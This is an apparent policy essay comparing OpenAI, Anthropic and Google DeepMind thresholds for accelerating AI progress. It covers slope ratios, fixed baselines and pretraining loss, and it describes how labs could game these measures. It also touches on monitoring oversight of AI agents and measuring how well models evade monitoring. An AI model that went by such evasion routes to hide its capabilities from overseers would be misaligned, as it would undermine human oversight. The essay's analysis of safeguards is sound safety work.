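*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's rule with those of the other two leading labs. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the limit is reached when a generational improvement takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. The framework gives the example of a step like the one from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3 taking four weeks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to a model that has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no number or dates.

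OpenAI's example sets a high threshold. On Anthropic's index, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, according to oaoage. Repeating that 6.5-point gain every four weeks would add about 85 points a year, nearly three times the slope METR found at Anthropic.

Neither company appears to publish a slope ratio that outsiders could compare with its threshold. Outsiders can fit one to released models on the public index, but that leaves out any models the labs use only internally. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is the nearest substitute.

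Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three labs of at least five times the baseline rate of progress for at least three months. They argue that OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's can require the same extra progress. With a baseline of 15 points a year, a lab that doubles its pace for a year ends up 15 points above the old trend. So does a lab that moves five times as fast for three months, because it gains 18.75 points instead of 3.75.

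The two rules are not equally protective, even though a lab would have made the same extra progress at the moment it crossed either limit. A lab that moved four times as fast for a whole year would finish 45 points above its old trend without crossing the fivefold limit. Claude Mythos Preview was not close to crossing it. Anterola and colleagues got a ratio of 2.7 when they measured from Claude Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier.

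A company could also avoid the limit by delaying a release. Suppose a lab gains 20 points in three months, which is 5.3 times the baseline rate. If it waits one more month to release the model, the measured rate falls to 4 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues recognize this problem and would prefer to use the date when a model became available internally, though confirming that date may require an audit.

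Their rule applies whatever caused the acceleration. They argue that faster progress raises other risks too, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because defenders have less time to prepare. This avoids the difficult question of how much of the acceleration AI caused, but it means an unusually large purchase of chips could trigger the rule. Ignoring the cause seems right for misuse risks, but it would give some false alarms about a runaway feedback loop, where the cause matters more.

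### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

A ratio is useful as a limit only if the slope it divides by stays the same. If the baseline moves forward each year, steady acceleration can continue indefinitely without looking unusual. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a fixed baseline period. The table shows what happens when a lab's pace rises by 40% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to the previous year | Ratio to year 1 |
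|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | | |
| 2 | 21 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1.4 | 2.0 (just under) |
| 4 | 41 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

A threshold of 2 triggers in the fourth year if the baseline is fixed, but never triggers if the baseline moves, even though the lab ends up nearly four times as fast.

OpenAI's rule uses a fixed baseline year, 2024. Anthropic's rule used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, until the company revised the wording in April 2026. Its baseline is now the fastest extended progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so someone has to decide when those contributions became significant. If Anthropic decided that they became significant only in late 2026, the recent rate of 29 points a year could become the baseline, and the threshold would rise from 30 to 58 points a year.

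The choice of baseline period matters even if nobody changes it later. Anthropic's slope of 29 is about 3.5 times the industry's pace before April 2024, but only 1.9 times the pace afterwards. This comparison mixes two indexes, but it suggests that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold under a baseline that ended in early 2024. One argument for the later period is that it describes the pace just before AI began to help much. Whichever period a company picks, it should publish the dates and the baseline slope in advance, and recompute both slopes whenever it refits the index.

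### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different basis for limits. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word), on average, in text it wasn't trained on. A log-perplexity of 0.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

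*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

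Lowering the loss from GPT-4.5's value of about 0.876 to 0.7 would have taken eight years at OpenAI's pace before February 2026. Cotra and Denain found that the pace since then has been seven times faster, which would shorten the time to a little over a year.

Loss has advantages over an index. It is measured on one fixed set of text, so nobody has to join old benchmarks to new ones, and it doesn't saturate the way a test does. A lab can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and long before release. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

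But a ratio of 7 in loss doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If that minimum is 0.5, a fall from 0.85 to 0.70 removes 43% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes 75%. Loss therefore has a scale problem too. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a model trained on more of that code could predict it better without being generally more capable.

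On December 4 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, he said that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, that a lab can shift the number through its choice of training setup or test format, and that a cap would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

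The first drawback is the best documented. The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss range from 130 to 140 on the AECI, and the gap is wider for OpenAI's models, especially o3:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the index rose 22 points, which is well over a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that gain.

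Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Only the second would have passed a limit of 0.7, although it is no better at predicting the text. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit first. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. One way is to measure loss per character on a shared text.

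### How a lab could game loss

A lab facing a cap on loss would want its model to look worse at prediction, which is easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. A subtler model could give almost no probability to the right token in just 0.2% of cases. With a loss of 50 on each, its average loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to hide nearly eight months of improvement at OpenAI's recent pace.

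Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether the missing ability returns. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have a good reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to change how it splits text, and either change could affect the loss.

Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to game than most other measures, unless someone deliberately sabotaged it on a known dataset. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman disagrees because he thinks a lab could easily raise perplexity while barely weakening the capabilities it cares about. Both think a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap computing power or require labs to wait before deploying new models. Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would be worse than other ways of slowing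 AI down but better than nothing, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance.

These weaknesses matter less for detecting acceleration than for limiting it. If a lab publishes both loss and index scores, either slope is harder to fake, because each requires a different method. Weakening a model's predictions would not lower its benchmark scores much, and tuning it for benchmarks after pretraining would not change its loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

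### Anthropic's three measurements

Neither measure shows much about who is doing the research or whether people still control it. The three figures Anthropic proposed in September address those questions.

The share of AI research that AI performs could rise well before the slope does, so it might give an earlier warning. It is also relevant to the second part of Anthropic's threshold, which concerns whether automation is a plausible cause. But a lab can automate a lot of routine work without becoming much faster, and it can raise the share by counting small tasks. The share should therefore come with a measure of output, such as how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result.

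Figures on how well people oversee AI agents matter because a lab with good oversight is safer than an equally fast one without it, though they don't help to estimate the slope. Counts of reviewed actions could look reassuring even if the reviewers missed the harmful ones. A better test would be to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

Figures on how the company divides its computing power would help separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra experiments. But they would not show improvements in what researchers get from each chip, and they depend on how the company classifies its work. For example, a project on controlling agents might count as safety research or product development.

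Anthropic published a snapshot of all three. One snapshot can't show a change of pace, so the company would need to repeat the measurements with the same definitions. Kaplan went further in his December reply, and oaoage reports that he wants to combine measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

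### Safeguards for the index

An index that can trigger a safety rule needs more protection than one that only describes progress. Four safeguards would address most ways of gaming it, but each leaves a gap.

Secret or newly written test items are the best protection against leaked questions, but they do little against a lab that has trained its models on the general format of the test. Keeping the items secret from the lab is also difficult when the model runs on the lab's own computers. Older models have to take each new set too, so labs should keep those models available.

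A fixed list of benchmarks, published before testing starts, stops a lab from choosing the tests on which its new model did best. It would also show if a lab had dropped hard tests to make its progress look slower. But labs can tune their models to the listed benchmarks, and the benchmarks eventually saturate. A reasonable rule would add a new benchmark only after several older models had been tested on it, and would require the lab to report the slope with and without it for a year.

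Outside scoring prevents selective reporting and differences in setup, since one organization can test every model with the same software and the same spending per question. It works well for released models, but outside scorers would have missed the unreleased ones. According to Globaia, those unreleased models are the main reason METR's slope ratio was higher than Anthropic's own. Outside scorers also can't be sure the version they test is the lab's best.

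Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access to its internal data, can address both problems. They can see unreleased models, check when staff first used them, and ask why a strong configuration is missing from the results. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With several organizations involved, each would feel less pressure to avoid criticizing the company.

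Embedded evaluators can improve the public evidence only as far as the lab allows. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. METR's October assessment gave readers a more independent judgment, but the redactions left them less able to check it.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
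| Secret or new test items | Leaked and memorized questions | Training for the test format |
| Fixed benchmark list | Choosing tests after seeing results | Tuning for the listed tests |
| Outside scoring | Selective reporting, unequal setups | Models that only staff can use |
| Embedded evaluators | Hidden models, misleading dates | Errors in evidence that readers can't see |

These safeguards work best together. Embedded evaluators could run secret test items on a lab's best internal model and on an older one, using a benchmark list and a baseline the lab published in advance. Every three months, they could publish the slope ratio with its uncertainty, whether or not the ratio had reached the threshold. Publishing it would reveal little about how the lab trains its models, and Anthropic has already let METR publish index scores for unreleased models.
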